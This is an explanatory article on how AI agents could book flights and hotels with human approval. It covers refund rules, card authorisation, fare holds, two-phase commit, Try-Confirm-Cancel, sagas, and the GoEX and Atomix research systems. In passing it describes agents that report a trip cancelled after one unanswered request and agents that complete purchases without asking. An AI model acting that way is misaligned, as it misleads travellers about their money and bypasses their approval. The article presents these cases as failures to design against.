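The 24-hour rule doesn't cover tickets booked through online travel agencies, travel agents or other third-party agents, according to the US Department of Transportation's *Refunds* page. A traveller who uses `book_trip` buys through a travel company and so has no right to the 24 hours, although the company can choose to offer something similar. It is less clear whether the rule applies when an AI agent fills in the form on the airline's own website, because the traveller looks like a direct customer but the airline might argue that the software is a third-party agent. According to the same page, airlines don't have to make changes for free, even to correct a misspelt name. An AI agent's typing error could therefore mean cancelling the ticket and buying another.

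The 24-hour rule has barely changed. Its wording on 9 July 2026 matched the text in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Customer Service Plan* (2012). The government amended another part of the same section on 2 July 2026, most likely through a US Department of Transportation rule that restored older requirements on fees for extras such as baggage. Crowell & Moring's *A Busy Week for Aviation Regulatory Developments* (2026) lists the department's other actions that week, and none concerns the 24-hour rule. The department is also working on new refund regulations. Their stated aim is to change which flights count as cancelled, according to Cozen O'Connor's *DOT Signals Deregulatory Shift for Aviation Consumer Protection* (2026). Lonely Planet's *Can You Get a Refund on Your Flight?* (2026), published on 20 November, still describes the 24-hour refund as available.

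Airlines' own policies change more often. *American Airlines tightens 24-hour refund policy to federal minimum* (Corry, 2026) reports that American used to give 24-hour refunds on bookings made as little as two days before departure, but has required at least seven days since 29 July 2026. According to an old reader question on the travel site Airfarewatchdog, American had earlier met the federal rule with a free hold instead of a refund. A tool with last year's policy in its code could promise a refund the airline no longer gives. The tool should therefore get the cancellation terms from the airline with every quote.

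### How a card authorisation works

A card payment can look like one event to the buyer, but it has at least two parts. The merchant obtains an authorisation, and then it captures the money, which means instructing the payment system to collect it. The sequence is as follows:

1. The merchant's payment processor sends the card details and the amount through the card network to the bank that issued the card.
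2. The bank checks that the card is valid, that the customer has enough money or credit, and that the purchase doesn't look fraudulent. It then accepts or declines the request, usually within seconds.
3. If it accepts, the bank reduces the customer's available balance or credit by that amount. The merchant hasn't received anything yet.
4. The merchant captures the full amount or part of it. If a shop authorises $60 for two items and one turns out to be unavailable, it might capture $45 and release the other $15.
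5. If the sale falls through, the merchant cancels the authorisation and the bank releases the funds. An authorisation that the merchant neither captures nor cancels eventually expires.

A merchant who needs more than the original amount generally has to obtain a further authorisation. The bank's acceptance concerns the card, not whether the customer wants the purchase, so an agent shouldn't treat it as evidence that the traveller agreed to anything.

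Time limits vary by processor and card type. According to *Delayed Capture of a Card Payment*, Square gives merchants seven days by default to capture or cancel an online payment, and 36 hours for one made in person with a card reader. If the merchant does neither, Square automatically captures or cancels the payment, depending on the merchant's settings. For a purchase that still needs the customer's approval, the only safe setting is to cancel the payment and release the money, because capturing it would treat a missing answer as approval.

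### Why an authorisation needs approval

An agent that authorises a card freely can leave the traveller short of money, even though nobody has paid and the merchant can cancel. The traveller can't use the authorised amount until the bank releases it. Suppose the traveller has $800 available and the agent authorises $420 for a flight, leaving $380. If the agent then finds a better flight for $455 and tries to authorise it before the bank has released the first amount, the bank will decline it.

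The effect can be worse with a debit card, because the reserved funds come from the traveller's bank account. A $420 authorisation might cause a rent payment to fail, even if the airline never collects the money. Some banks take days to make the funds available again after the authorisation is cancelled.

An agent comparing flights should therefore use quotes or free holds. Authorising a card for three $420 flights would tie up $1,260, even though the traveller would buy only one of them.

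The traveller doesn't need to approve authorisation and capture separately. If the airline will do both within a day, for the same amount, one approval of the purchase can reasonably cover both. If the merchant will capture the money weeks later, the approval page should state when and the maximum amount. The merchant might need a second authorisation if the first expires before the goods are ready. The original approval can cover that too, provided the page disclosed it and the price and terms haven't changed.

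### One flight from quote to capture

The following timeline shows the steps in order for the invented $420 flight. The airline offers a free 24-hour hold with a guaranteed price, charges $200 to cancel once it has issued the ticket, and takes the card payment itself.

| Time | Event | The traveller's money | Cost of cancelling at this point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday, 3:00 p.m. | Quote: the travel company returns a fare of $420 | Unaffected | $0 |
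| Monday, 3:05 p.m. | Hold: the airline reserves a seat at $420 until 3:05 p.m. on Tuesday | Unaffected | $0, but the airline has the traveller's name and contact details |
| Tuesday, 10:00 a.m. | Approval: the traveller accepts the price and terms | Unaffected | $0 |
| Tuesday, 10:01 a.m. | Authorisation: the bank sets aside $420 | $420 less available | $0, but the bank may take days to release the funds |
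| Tuesday, 10:02 a.m. | Ticketing: the airline issues the ticket | $420 less available | $200 |
| Tuesday, 8:00 p.m. | Capture: the airline collects the fare | $420 paid | $200, with a refund of $220 |

The cost of cancelling rises to $200 when the airline issues the ticket, ten hours before it collects any money. If the traveller asked about the purchase at noon on Tuesday, an agent could truthfully reply that the airline hadn't taken the payment yet, and the traveller might wrongly conclude that cancelling was still free. The agent should therefore report whether the airline has issued the ticket. Asking for approval just before capture would be too late to avoid the $200 cost.

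If the traveller cancelled at noon, the airline could capture $200 of the authorised $420 and release the other $220. After 8 p.m., it would have to send a refund instead.

The order of the steps also makes failures easier to recover from. If the bank declines the card at 10:01 a.m., the hold still has about five hours left, so the traveller can try another card without losing the fare. If the card is accepted but the airline can't issue the ticket, the airline can cancel the authorisation. If it had already captured the money, the traveller would have to wait for a refund.

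The 24-hour rule wouldn't remove the $200 fee, even if the traveller had booked directly with the airline, because an airline that offers a free hold doesn't also have to offer free cancellation. If the airline had chosen free cancellation instead, the traveller might have had to pay $420 on Monday to secure the fare, but could have cancelled without charge until Tuesday afternoon. A free hold suits someone who hasn't decided yet, while free cancellation suits someone who has decided but might discover a mistake.

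### Hotels and shops

Hotels often let guests reserve a room long before they pay. Booking.com's *Payment timings*, written for companies that sell rooms through its system, describes three main arrangements. With `pay_online_now`, the guest pays when booking. With `pay_at_the_property`, the guest pays at check-in, although some hotels also require instalments before arrival. With `pay_online_later`, the guest pays before the free cancellation period ends.

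A free cancellation period partly serves the purpose of a fare hold, since the traveller has a room and can still give it up at no cost. But if the traveller forgets about the booking, a held seat goes back on sale, whereas the payment for a `pay_online_later` room goes through. An agent that books such a room provisionally therefore has to ask the traveller again before the free period ends, and cancel if the traveller still hasn't approved the stay. The agent's software needs to ask well in advance, in case the traveller is asleep or on a plane.

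In PayPal's example, a hotel authorises a card at booking and captures the money at check-in or check-out. This works for a stay later in the week, but if the stay is two months away, an authorisation with a seven-day limit would expire long before the guest arrived. The hotel would then need a new authorisation or a different way to secure payment.

Shops commonly authorise a card when the customer orders and capture the money when they send the goods. PayPal lists other uses for delayed capture, such as pre-orders, made-to-order items and valuable goods that someone has to authenticate before the sale goes ahead. Adding an item to the basket often doesn't reserve it, so it can sell out while the buyer is considering the total. Most shops can tolerate this because they can restock or offer a similar product. Airlines and hotels can't do that once a flight is full or a night has passed, so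 holds are more useful to their customers but also more expensive for the seller.

### What free holds cost sellers

An airline can't sell a seat to anyone else while it is under a free hold. This costs the airline nothing if the flight leaves half empty, but if the hold covers the last seat, the airline may turn away someone who was ready to pay and then see the hold lapse.

Suppose a lapsed hold has a 5% chance of costing the airline a $420 sale, an average loss of $21. People usually hold few flights they don't intend to take, because each hold requires some effort. An agent could easily hold three flights while its user decides, then let two lapse. On these invented figures, the airlines would lose an average of $42 for every ticket sold this way. The odds of losing a sale would also rise as more agents did this, because more seats on popular flights would be on hold at once.

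Price guarantees add another cost. The traveller can take the guaranteed price if the fare rises, or let the hold lapse and buy the cheaper ticket if it falls. Few people check fares every ten minutes, but an agent can. With free cancellation, an agent could likewise buy a ticket, keep searching for 24 hours and switch if it found a lower fare.

Holds are also open to deliberate abuse. Someone with no intention of paying can use software to reserve every seat on a flight, then reserve each one again when its hold lapses. Security specialists call this *denial of inventory*. A competitor could do it to make a flight look full, or a reseller to keep tickets away from ordinary buyers.

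American replaced its free hold with refunds and then restricted the refunds. These decisions are consistent with these concerns but aren't strong evidence for them, because an airline might prefer immediate payment for many other reasons. The cost of holds probably differs greatly between a quiet Tuesday flight and the last flight before a holiday. Sellers could measure it by comparing the sales they lose to lapsed holds with the sales that holds help them complete.

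The simplest remedy is a shorter hold. Someone who already has the approval page open may need only 30 minutes, which keeps the seat off sale for much less time than a 24-hour hold. That would be too short for Duffel's employee, whose manager might not answer until the next day. An airline could also reserve the seat without guaranteeing the price, which would stop agents from using holds to bet on fares. The traveller would then have to approve any increase.

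Sellers can also charge for a hold. The US Department of Transportation's 2013 guidance allows airlines to sell "fare locks", which hold a fare for a fee. An airline that complies with the 24-hour rule by offering free cancellation can charge for a fare lock of any length, but one that complies by offering free holds can charge only for time beyond the first 24 hours. A fee of $21 would cover the average loss in the example, and the airline could deduct it from the fare if the traveller bought the ticket. A deposit works similarly, except that the seller may keep a larger sum if the buyer doesn't return.

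Fees and deposits discourage agents from reserving flights that their users probably won't take, but they also make the hold a payment. The traveller then has to approve the fee before seeing whether the trip is worth buying. An agent comparing three flights has to ask about three fees, or hold one flight and rely on quotes for the other two.

Limiting holds per passenger would avoid this extra question. An airline could allow each person one free hold per route and date, which is enough for a traveller making a real decision. However, to recognise the same passenger across different agents and travel companies, the airline would need the traveller's real name before they had decided to buy anything.

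## Completing several bookings together, or undoing them

Fare holds and card authorisations protect one purchase at a time, but a trip usually needs several. Suppose the airline and the hotel each have their own booking tool. The traveller approves the $420 flight, and the airline issues the ticket. Ten minutes later the traveller approves the $300 room, but someone else has just booked the last one. The traveller now has a flight but nowhere to stay, and cancelling the ticket costs $200.

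The same thing can happen inside `book_trip`, which also buys the flight first, but there the gap between the two purchases lasts a few seconds. Asking a person to approve each purchase separately lengthens the gap to minutes or hours, and the room can sell out in that time.

Database engineers have worked on this problem since the 1970s, because bank transfers raise it too. The money has to both leave one account and reach the other, or not move at all. One solution is to get a promise from every seller before completing any purchase. The other is to buy each item straight away and reverse the earlier purchases if a later one fails.

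### Two-phase commit, message by message

To engineers, a *transaction* is a group of steps that must either all take effect or all fail. In *The Transaction Concept*, the computer scientist Jim Gray (1981) traces the idea to contract law and compares it to a wedding. The minister asks both partners whether they agree, and pronounces them married only after both have said "I do".

*Two-phase commit* is a protocol that works the same way, and Gray (1978), in *Notes on data base operating systems*, gave an early published account of it. Lecture slides from UC San Diego, *Atomic Commit* (2009), credit the first design to Nico Garzado of IBM, who produced it in 1971 for Italy's social security department. A program called the coordinator plays the minister. If the participants were the airline's and the hotel's systems, the protocol would run as follows:

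1. The coordinator sends each participant a "prepare" message describing its part of the trip.
2. Each participant checks that it can do its part. If so, it saves everything it needs to finish the job, even after a crash, and replies "yes". Otherwise it replies "no".
3. The coordinator decides. If every reply is "yes", it records a decision to commit. A single "no", or a reply that never comes, means that it abandons the whole transaction.
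4. The coordinator sends the decision to each participant.
5. Each participant carries out the decision and acknowledges it. The coordinator repeats the message to any participant that hasn't acknowledged.

A participant can back out only until it replies "yes", because after that the coordinator may already have told the others to go ahead. Balazinska's lecture slides (2012) show what goes wrong if the coordinator skips the "prepare" messages and tells everyone to commit. The coordinator might crash after reaching the airline but before reaching the hotel, and the hotel might already have cancelled the booking.

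The natural place for the traveller's approval is between the last "yes" and the coordinator's decision, when the flight and the room are both available at a known total of $720 and the traveller hasn't bought anything. If the traveller approved the trip earlier, one of the sellers might turn out to be unable to provide it, and if the approval came later, the sellers would already have started to complete their bookings.

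### Why a person's thinking time breaks it

Once the airline's system has replied "yes", it must remain able to complete the booking until it receives the decision. Databases normally ensure this with *locks*, which stop other transactions from changing a record until the current one finishes. If the lock covers the record of how many seats are left, nobody else can buy a seat on that flight while the traveller reads the terms.

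This is tolerable for a second or two. In 1981, the largest airlines and banks had about 100 transactions in progress at any moment, according to Gray, and each lasted about that long. If each took two seconds and then waited ten minutes for a person, it would stay open about 300 times as long, and the same amount of business would mean about 30,000 open transactions. Gray also estimated that deadlocks, in which two transactions each wait for a record the other has locked, increase with the square of the number in progress. By that estimate, they would become about 90,000 times as frequent. The estimate is unlikely to hold so far from the conditions he was describing, but it helps explain why database designers don't leave transactions open while someone decides.

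Crashes and network failures lengthen the wait. According to lecture notes from the University of Washington, a network failure can block a participant for an arbitrarily long time. Gray and Lamport (2004), in *Consensus on Transaction Commit*, reduce this risk by using several coordinators, so that the protocol can continue as long as a majority of them are working. But extra coordinators don't help when the protocol is waiting for an answer from a traveller who has gone to lunch.

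An airline also has little commercial reason to let a stranger's software lock its records, since anyone could use that power to stop sales. Ordinary web services have no standard mechanism for transactions either, as Mihindukulasooriya, García-Castro and colleagues note in *A Survey of RESTful Transaction Models*.

Gray saw the difficulty early, using the example of a travel agent who has to arrange flights, a car and hotel rooms for one customer. He wrote that the transaction concept as he had described it "crumbles under this example". The customer thinks of the trip as one transaction, but the airline treats its part as complete once it has made the reservation, and the agent can't simply abort it.

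### Try-Confirm-Cancel

*Try-Confirm-Cancel* keeps the two phases but replaces the locks with holds that expire. Pardon and Pautasso (2014), in *Atomic Distributed Transactions*, derive it from a journey that needs connecting flights on two airlines. They make four assumptions:

- Each airline runs its own system, independently of the other.
- Either booking can fail for a reason that trying again won't fix, such as a full flight.
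- The traveller wants both flights or neither.
- Each airline is willing to reserve a seat for a limited time.

One airline may reserve a seat before the other turns out to be full, so each reservation needs a *cancel* operation. Each airline also needs to know when it can stop expecting a cancellation and charge the customer. Only the software arranging the whole journey tracks every reservation, so it has to send each airline a *confirm* request once all the seats are reserved. If an airline receives neither request before the hold expires, it cancels the reservation itself.

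The expiry time makes this practical for people. Under Try-Confirm-Cancel, a seller gives up its right to back out only until a time it has chosen, whereas two-phase commit binds it until the coordinator decides, however long that takes.

| | Two-phase commit with locks | Try-Confirm-Cancel |
|---|---|---|
| What the seller sets aside | Database records, which may affect other customers | One seat or one room |
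| How long the promise lasts | Until the decision arrives | Until the stated expiry |
| What happens if the coordinator disappears | The seller may have to wait | The hold lapses |
| What happens if the traveller never answers | The records stay locked until the coordinator gives up | The hold lapses |

The coordinator can be a fairly simple program that needs a web link and an expiry time for each reservation. To complete the trip, it sends a confirm request to each link. Sellers have to treat a repeated request as the same request, so a coordinator that crashes halfway through can restart and confirm whatever is left. A cancel request is optional and lets the seller resell the seat sooner. The coordinator can ignore an error in response, because the reservation will expire anyway.

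Oracle's *Try-Confirm/Cancel Transaction Protocol* describes a commercial product that already supports this method. *The Atomic Web Browser*, by Pautasso and Babazadeh, presents a browser in which a person makes reservations on several sites. When the person indicates that they have finished, the browser confirms all the reservations. Human approval therefore comes between the two phases of two-phase commit, although the browser works only with sites that support the method.

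An agent could visit the booking sites for the traveller. The traveller could still decide on the flight and the hotel separately, as long as the software collected both answers before confirming either booking. If the traveller accepted the flight but disliked the hotel, the agent could keep the flight on hold while it looked for another room.

Pardon and Pautasso set security aside in their published design. Their coordinator confirms whatever list of reservation links it receives and has no field for a person's approval. If the model had those links, it could complete the trip without asking anyone. Ordinary software should therefore hold the links and require the same proof of approval that `confirm_trip` requires.

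A hold also doesn't guarantee that the card will work. If the airline accepts the card and the hotel's payment then fails, the traveller has a flight but no hotel. The software can avoid this by placing the holds, getting the traveller's approval, and then having both merchants authorise the card before either confirms. If the bank declines either amount, the merchants cancel any authorisation already made, and the holds can lapse.

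### How long the traveller has to decide

If a confirm request arrives after a hold has expired, the seller will refuse it. By then another seller may have confirmed its own part. Pardon and Pautasso call this an anomaly that a person has to sort out, and they allow the coordinator to abandon the transaction if any hold is too close to expiring. The coordinator can turn "too close" into a deadline for the traveller's answer:

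**approval deadline = earliest hold expiry − time to confirm every booking − safety margin**

The deadline is *D* = min(*e*₁, …, *e*ₙ) − (*c*₁ + … + *c*ₙ) − *m*, where *e*₁ to *e*ₙ are the times the holds expire, *c*₁ to *c*ₙ are how long the confirmations take, and *m* is a margin.

Suppose the airline holds the seat for 24 hours and the hotel holds the room for 30 minutes, both starting at 3:00 p.m. Each of the two confirmations takes up to one minute, and the margin is five minutes. The hotel's hold expires first, so it sets the deadline for both bookings. The traveller has 30 − 2 − 5 = 23 minutes and must answer by 3:23 p.m.

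The approval page should show 3:23 as the deadline, not 3:30. An answer at 3:22 leaves time for both confirmations, and for repeating one if its reply gets lost. If the traveller answers at 3:26, the software shouldn't try to confirm anything, even though both holds are still valid. It should get a new hold on the room and ask the traveller again.

The margin has to cover card authorisations, slow replies and small differences between the companies' clocks. If the bank asks the traveller for a security code, five minutes may not be enough. The confirmation times should also be close to the slowest that the sellers' systems produce, so a confirmation that averages ten seconds but sometimes takes a minute should count as a minute.

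The 23 minutes start when the hotel places its hold, which may be before the traveller sees anything. If the agent holds the room first and then spends eight minutes finding a flight, the traveller has only 15 minutes left. The agent should choose both items using quotes, place the longer hold first and the shorter one last, and then immediately ask the traveller for approval. If a price guarantee ends before the hold does, the deadline is when the guarantee ends.

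The formula is slightly stricter than necessary. If the software always confirmed the hotel first, only that confirmation would have to finish before 3:30, and the traveller could have 24 minutes. But subtracting the time for both confirmations is safe in any order, which matters more than an extra minute.

A 30-minute hold is useless if the manager won't answer until tomorrow, whichever version of the formula is used. Pardon and Pautasso suggest that a seller could offer some customers longer holds or charge for an extension. Otherwise, the agent can wait until the manager is available before holding the room.

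Even a careful deadline can't remove the risk. The airline might confirm at 3:24, and the hotel's system might then fail and stay down until the room hold lapses. Confirming the hotel first would be better here because its hold is shorter and, if the flight then fails, canceling the room costs $50, compared with $200 for canceling the flight.

### Sellers that don't offer holds

Many sellers don't offer holds, but software can manage a trip that includes one such seller. Suppose the hotel takes only immediate, non-refundable payment, while the airline offers a hold. The software can hold the flight, get the traveller's approval for the whole trip and then try to buy the room. If the purchase succeeds, the software confirms the flight. If the hotel has sold out, the software releases the seat and the traveller owes nothing.

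This works because the hotel purchase is the last step that can still fail. The airline has already promised the seat, so the result of the hotel purchase determines whether the whole trip is booked and replaces the coordinator's decision. The usual deadline applies, and the room purchase counts as one of the confirmations. If the hotel's reply is lost, the software has to find out whether the purchase went through before it confirms or releases the flight.

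Now suppose the airline doesn't offer holds either. Whether the software buys the flight or the room first, it may then find that the other is sold out. Sending both requests at once doesn't help, because one can succeed while the other fails. Only one sale can come last, so the other has to be completed before anyone knows whether the last one will succeed.

Mohammadi and colleagues conclude that a runtime above the tools can't make two irreversible effects all-or-nothing unless the tools support two-phase commit or Try-Confirm-Cancel. If one effect has happened and another keeps failing, Atomix retries a limited number of times, then stops and records which effects happened and which didn't.

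The agent can instead look for a different hotel that offers a hold, or for a room with free cancellation in case the flight booking fails. Otherwise, the approval page should state the risk so the traveller can decide whether to take it: "If the hotel sells out after we buy your flight, cancelling the flight will cost $200."

The email to the host doesn't count as a second irreversible step in this sense. The trip doesn't depend on it, so the software can send it after both bookings exist and try again later if the mail server is down.

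### Sagas: buying now and compensating later

The alternative is to let each purchase take effect immediately and be ready to reverse it. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987) proposed this in *Sagas* for long database transactions, which delay shorter ones by holding shared resources. A long transaction might take hours or days, in some cases because it pauses for user input.

A *saga* splits the long transaction into a chain of short ones. Each commits as soon as it finishes, so nothing stays locked while the next one waits. Each also has a *compensation*, a new action that offsets it. If every step succeeds, the saga runs T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on. If the third step fails, the saga will have run T₁ and T₂, and it then runs their compensations in reverse order, C₂ and then C₁. For a trip, T₁ might buy a flight and C₁ might cancel it.

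The main advantage of a saga is that sellers don't have to offer anything new. Airlines, hotels and shops already accept cancellations and returns, but many don't offer holds. A saga can also last as long as the traveller likes. It could include a flight bought in March and a hotel booked in May, a gap too long for any free hold to cover.

Gray had outlined the record-keeping six years earlier. For each completed step, a log should record the name of its compensation and the details needed to run it, where both the software and its users can see them. The log might contain the airline's cancellation tool, the ticket number and the $200 fee. If nothing else works, he suggested, the compensation could send a person the message "Help, I can't handle this".

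A compensation corrects a completed step but doesn't restore the earlier state. Gray compares it to bookkeeping, in which an accountant corrects a mistaken entry by adding another, never by erasing the first. Other people can also act on a step before the saga reverses it. For example, if the traveller has booked the last seat on a flight, another customer may take the train instead, and cancelling the seat later doesn't help that customer.

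Compensations can fail too, for example if the airline's system is down or its reply to the cancellation gets lost. The software has to keep retrying with the same idempotency key and keep a record of the remaining steps that will survive a crash. An agent that reports "trip cancelled" after sending one unanswered request may leave the traveller paying for a flight they believe was cancelled.

A compensation that costs money is also a consequential step, so it needs approval. The software could ask when the hotel booking fails, but the traveller may be asleep, and a delay may increase the fee. The original approval page can instead let the traveller choose in advance between options such as "cancel the flight for up to $200" and "keep the flight and ask me".

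### GoEX and the case for checking afterwards

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley and their colleagues have applied this idea to agents in *GoEX* (Patil, Zhang et al., 2024). They argue that people should often check what an agent has done instead of what it proposes to do. Checking beforehand means reading code or a tool call and predicting its effects, which is difficult even for programmers, and looking at the result is often easier. If an agent has rearranged a week of meetings, its owner can see at a glance that Tuesday is now too full, but might not have noticed this from a list of twelve requests to move calendar entries.

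Letting an agent act first is reasonable only if its mistakes do little lasting harm. GoEX therefore relies on two protections: *undo*, which reverses an action, and *damage confinement*, which limits the harm from actions that can't be reversed. For example, the paper suggests confining damage by letting an agent read email but not send it. The right limits depend on the user, who might accept the risk of a pizza going to the wrong address but not want the agent to have access to their bank account.

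When an agent uses an online service, GoEX first looks for a matching undo action in a stored table. If it finds none, it prompts the language model to write one, then records whether that action worked. The researchers acknowledge that this gives no guarantee, and describe their approach as allowing the model to be wrong at most once. One failure may be acceptable for a deleted chat message, but failing to reverse a $420 purchase is expensive. Developers who need more certainty can fill in the table themselves and restrict the agent to actions they know are reversible.

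GoEX gives users two ways to undo changes to a database. In the first, the model writes an operation that reverses the change. The system can test this operation first on a small imitation of the database, which the model also writes. The second way keeps the database transaction open until the user accepts or rejects the result. This guarantees that the change can be reversed, but it slows the system down, and other users may have to wait for the transaction to finish. The reversing operation doesn't make them wait, but it may not work properly.

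The argument for checking afterwards is strongest when no good preview exists. The researchers compare it to tasting a cake instead of reading the recipe, and accept that for something like an audit report it may be better to check the process. A purchase usually has a good preview in the quote, which gives the dates, total and cancellation fees as plainly as the confirmation sent after payment. A traveller who would notice "Friday" on the ticket is just as likely to notice it on the quote, when correcting it is still free. The difficulty of reading code therefore justifies showing people something better than a raw tool call, but not buying the flight before they check it.

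The GoEX paper itself suggests that services offer "dry runs", which would show users the effects of an action and let them approve it before it becomes final. The paper presents a design and a working prototype, but no experiment on whether people catch more mistakes before or after an action.

Later systems still use undo but rely on it less. Atomix still reverses refundable bookings, but it holds back emails and other effects that nobody can undo. Mohammadi and colleagues also expect developers to specify how to reverse each action, whereas GoEX can leave this to the model. The next section covers how well this worked in their tests.

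Sun, Wang and Li (2026), in *Agentic Transaction*, go further and propose that an agent's effects should become visible only after the required steps and checks succeed. If they fail, the system reverses or compensates for whatever it can. The researchers tested it on data analysis, where failed work can stay in a private workspace until the agent discards it. They acknowledge that outside services that don't support transactions are harder to handle. Hotel booking services are among these, so the results provide little evidence about travel.

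### The same hotel failure under both methods

The table below shows what happens when the hotel turns out to be full. On the left, the software gets holds before it buys anything. On the right, it buys each item immediately and compensates if something fails. The traveller on the right approved the whole trip just before 3:00 p.m., and the agent emails the host as soon as it has a flight.

| Time | Holds first | Buying and undoing |
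|---|---|---|
| 3:00 p.m. | The airline holds a seat at $420 | The airline issues a $420 ticket |
| 3:01 p.m. | The hotel has no room | The agent emails the host with the arrival time |
| 3:02 p.m. | The software releases the seat | The hotel has no room |
| 3:03 p.m. | The agent looks for another hotel | The software cancels the flight |
| Money lost | $0 | $200 |
| What the host knows | Nothing | The traveller is coming on a flight that no longer exists |
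| What the airline knows | The traveller's name and contact details | The same, plus the passport number |

The traveller on the left hasn't had to answer any questions, because the software found the problem before it had a complete trip to offer. The traveller on the right has lost $200 and has to explain the mistake to the host. A second email can correct the first, but the host may already have taken the day off work.

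A better saga would send the email last, so that only the $200 would be lost. The order of the bookings also matters. Booking the flight first loses the traveller $200 whenever the hotel booking fails, while booking the hotel first loses them $50 whenever the flight booking fails. If the hotel booking fails with probability *h* and the flight booking with probability *f*, and both are small, the average losses are about 200*h* and 50*f* dollars respectively. Booking the hotel first is therefore cheaper unless the flight booking is more than four times as likely to fail as the hotel booking. `book_trip` buys the flight first, which is the more expensive order if the risks are similar.

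### When undoing is the better choice

Holds aren't always worth their cost. Suppose the airline charges $21 for a hold, as in the earlier example, and there is a 5% chance that the hotel will be full. Buying the flight immediately and cancelling if necessary would lose $200 on 5% of trips, an average of $10 per trip. This is cheaper on average than paying $21 for a hold every time, until the chance of failure reaches 10.5%. A company that books thousands of trips could reasonably choose to cancel when necessary, while a traveller who can't afford to lose $200 might prefer to pay for the hold.

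The choice is easier when cancelling is free. A traveller who can cancel a flight for free within 24 hours could approve and buy it, then look for a hotel. If every suitable hotel is full, they can get the fare back. Edits to a document and entries in a private calendar are even easier to undo, because the software can restore the earlier version in moments and nobody else needs to know.

Undoing may also be the only option, either because no seller offers a hold or because the arrangements will take weeks. A couple planning a wedding can't keep the venue, the caterer and the band on hold until all three are certain, so they pay one deposit after another and accept that they may lose some. If the items are equally likely to stay available, an agent should first book those with the cheapest cancellation terms. Before asking about each new deposit, it should show the couple the total they would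 lose if they cancelled.

Even then, the software shouldn't automatically reverse everything when a step fails, because the customer may not want that. If the $300 hotel is full and a similar one nearby costs $340, the traveller can keep the trip for an extra $40. A saga that automatically cancelled the flight would have cost $200 and left them with no trip.

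## Leaving the tools unchanged and holding back their effects

The remedies so far all require a seller or travel company to split a tool, offer a hold or accept a confirm request. An agent may use tools from dozens of suppliers, many of which won't make these changes. But the runtime already passes every call to every tool, so a developer could add a safeguard there once, without changing the tools. The runtime would then control which calls go out immediately, which wait, and when their effects become final.

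*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory and permissions over long periods, found that only 27 of the 435 works it examined offered any way to roll back an agent's actions. The research systems Atomix and Cordon go further and can delay some effects until the whole task has passed its checks.

### How Atomix handles a trip

Ordinary runtimes treat a tool's effects as final once the tool replies. If a flight tool returns a confirmation, the traveller has a ticket even if the hotel booking fails. Mohammadi and colleagues designed Atomix to separate running a tool from settling its effects. It groups related calls into one transaction and settles all their effects at the end.

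To do this, Atomix needs facts about each tool that the tool doesn't supply. A developer provides them in an *adapter*, a small piece of code between the runtime and the tool. The adapter states what a call affects (such as a particular reservation), whether the effect is reversible, and how to recognise a repeated request. It can also contain instructions for undoing the effect.

In the researchers' example, an agent reserves a hotel, a flight and a rental car, and then emails a confirmation:

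1. The agent calls the three reservation tools. Their adapters label reservations as reversible, sometimes at a cost, so Atomix runs the calls immediately and the agent receives the sellers' real confirmations.
2. The agent calls the email tool. Nobody can recall an email, so the adapter keeps the call and tells the agent that the message is in a queue.
3. Once no calls are still running, the software that coordinates the agent *seals* the transaction, which means that nothing more can join it. If a tool produces another effect after this, Atomix aborts the transaction.
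4. Atomix checks that no earlier work on the same reservations is unfinished and that nothing the agent relied on has changed. It can also run a final check supplied by the developer.
5. If everything passes, Atomix commits the transaction by sending the email and accepting the reservations as final. If the flight has failed, it discards the email and cancels the other reservations, starting with the latest.

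The fourth step matters when several agents work on the same booking. In a simulation, four agents handled conflicting requests about one retail order, such as cancelling it and changing its delivery address. When the software locked the order only during each call, the agents made about five conflicting changes per run. With Atomix they made none in 100 runs.

### Where a person's approval would fit

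Mohammadi and colleagues tested Atomix without a human approver. The obvious place to add one is the developer's check in the fourth step. This check matters because Atomix itself doesn't check whether a transaction makes sense. In one test, Atomix committed all 22 invalid transactions without such a check and none with it.

This is a good moment to ask about the email, because the traveller can read the final text, with the real booking details, and reject it before it goes out. But it is too late to ask about the purchases. If the airline and the hotel have their own tools, and the adapters label both purchases as reversible at a cost, Atomix will already have bought the $420 flight and the $300 room. Refusing now would cost the traveller $250 in cancellation fees, and the airline would still have the passport number. The researchers acknowledge that sellers see reversible effects as soon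 as the agent calls the tool, and describe this as a tradeoff of working with unmodified services.

The developer could instead label the purchases as irreversible, so that Atomix holds them back too. The traveller could then approve the trip before anyone pays. However, delaying a purchase request doesn't reserve anything. The airline hasn't received the request, so it can sell the seat to someone else or raise the fare to $455. The agent also has no booking reference to put in the email, and the approval page can't show a reliable price unless another tool has supplied a quote.

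Holding back effects therefore works better for messages, such as an email to the host, than for purchases, because an item can sell out while the traveller reviews the purchase. A purchase still needs a quote, and preferably a hold, from the seller.

### What the Atomix tests found

The most relevant test used a workflow that mixed reversible steps with a message to a real receiving server. The researchers made the workflow fail in five ways, running 100 trials of each, and counted how often the message went out anyway. They wrote their own versions of the competing methods, so the results concern general techniques rather than commercial products.

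| Method | Invalid messages sent, out of 500 | What caused them |
|---|---|---|
| Atomix | 0 | None |
| Try-Confirm-Cancel | 0 | None |
| Locks with a log and rollback | 0 | None |
| Checkpoint replay, which restores a saved state and runs the steps again | 200 | Tool failures and timeouts |
| Atomix with the wrong label on the message | 300 | Abandoned plans, outdated information and timeouts |
| Saga | 400 | Everything except a veto by the final check |
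| No protection | 500 | All five failures |

Every method also delivered all 500 valid messages in a companion test, so Atomix didn't reach zero failures by blocking everything. With this many trials, the true failure rate could still be as high as 0.74%. Atomix tied with Try-Confirm-Cancel, which suggests that holding the message back prevents the failures, whichever software does it. A saga does badly because nothing can compensate for an email that someone has already read.

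The 300 messages sent with the wrong label show how much Atomix depends on its adapters. In a separate test with 200 trials of each type of mistake, a wrong label let 17 irreversible effects through. Missing instructions for undoing an effect let 35 through, although Atomix raised an alert. When adapters described the affected resources too narrowly, Atomix allowed 66 conflicts. Describing them too broadly was safe but can make unrelated work wait.

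Developers can't solve this by copying the suppliers' labels. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, collected the labels on 98,291 tools from the Model Context Protocol's official registry in July 2026. One publisher supplied 45% of these tools and filled in all four labels on each. Of the rest, 47% had no labels. Only 13% of all the tools had a meaningful label for whether their changes were destructive, since the question doesn't apply to tools that only read. None of the labels covers how to undo an action or check whether it happened, so whoever writes an adapter has to find this out another way.

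Mohammadi and colleagues needed about 17 lines of adapter code per tool for Atomix, compared with about 50 lines per tool for Try-Confirm-Cancel. For the prototype's 20 tools, that is roughly 340 lines against 1,000. But Atomix also needs about 500 lines of shared code, while their version of Try-Confirm-Cancel needed 115. On these figures, Atomix requires less code overall only with 12 or more tools.

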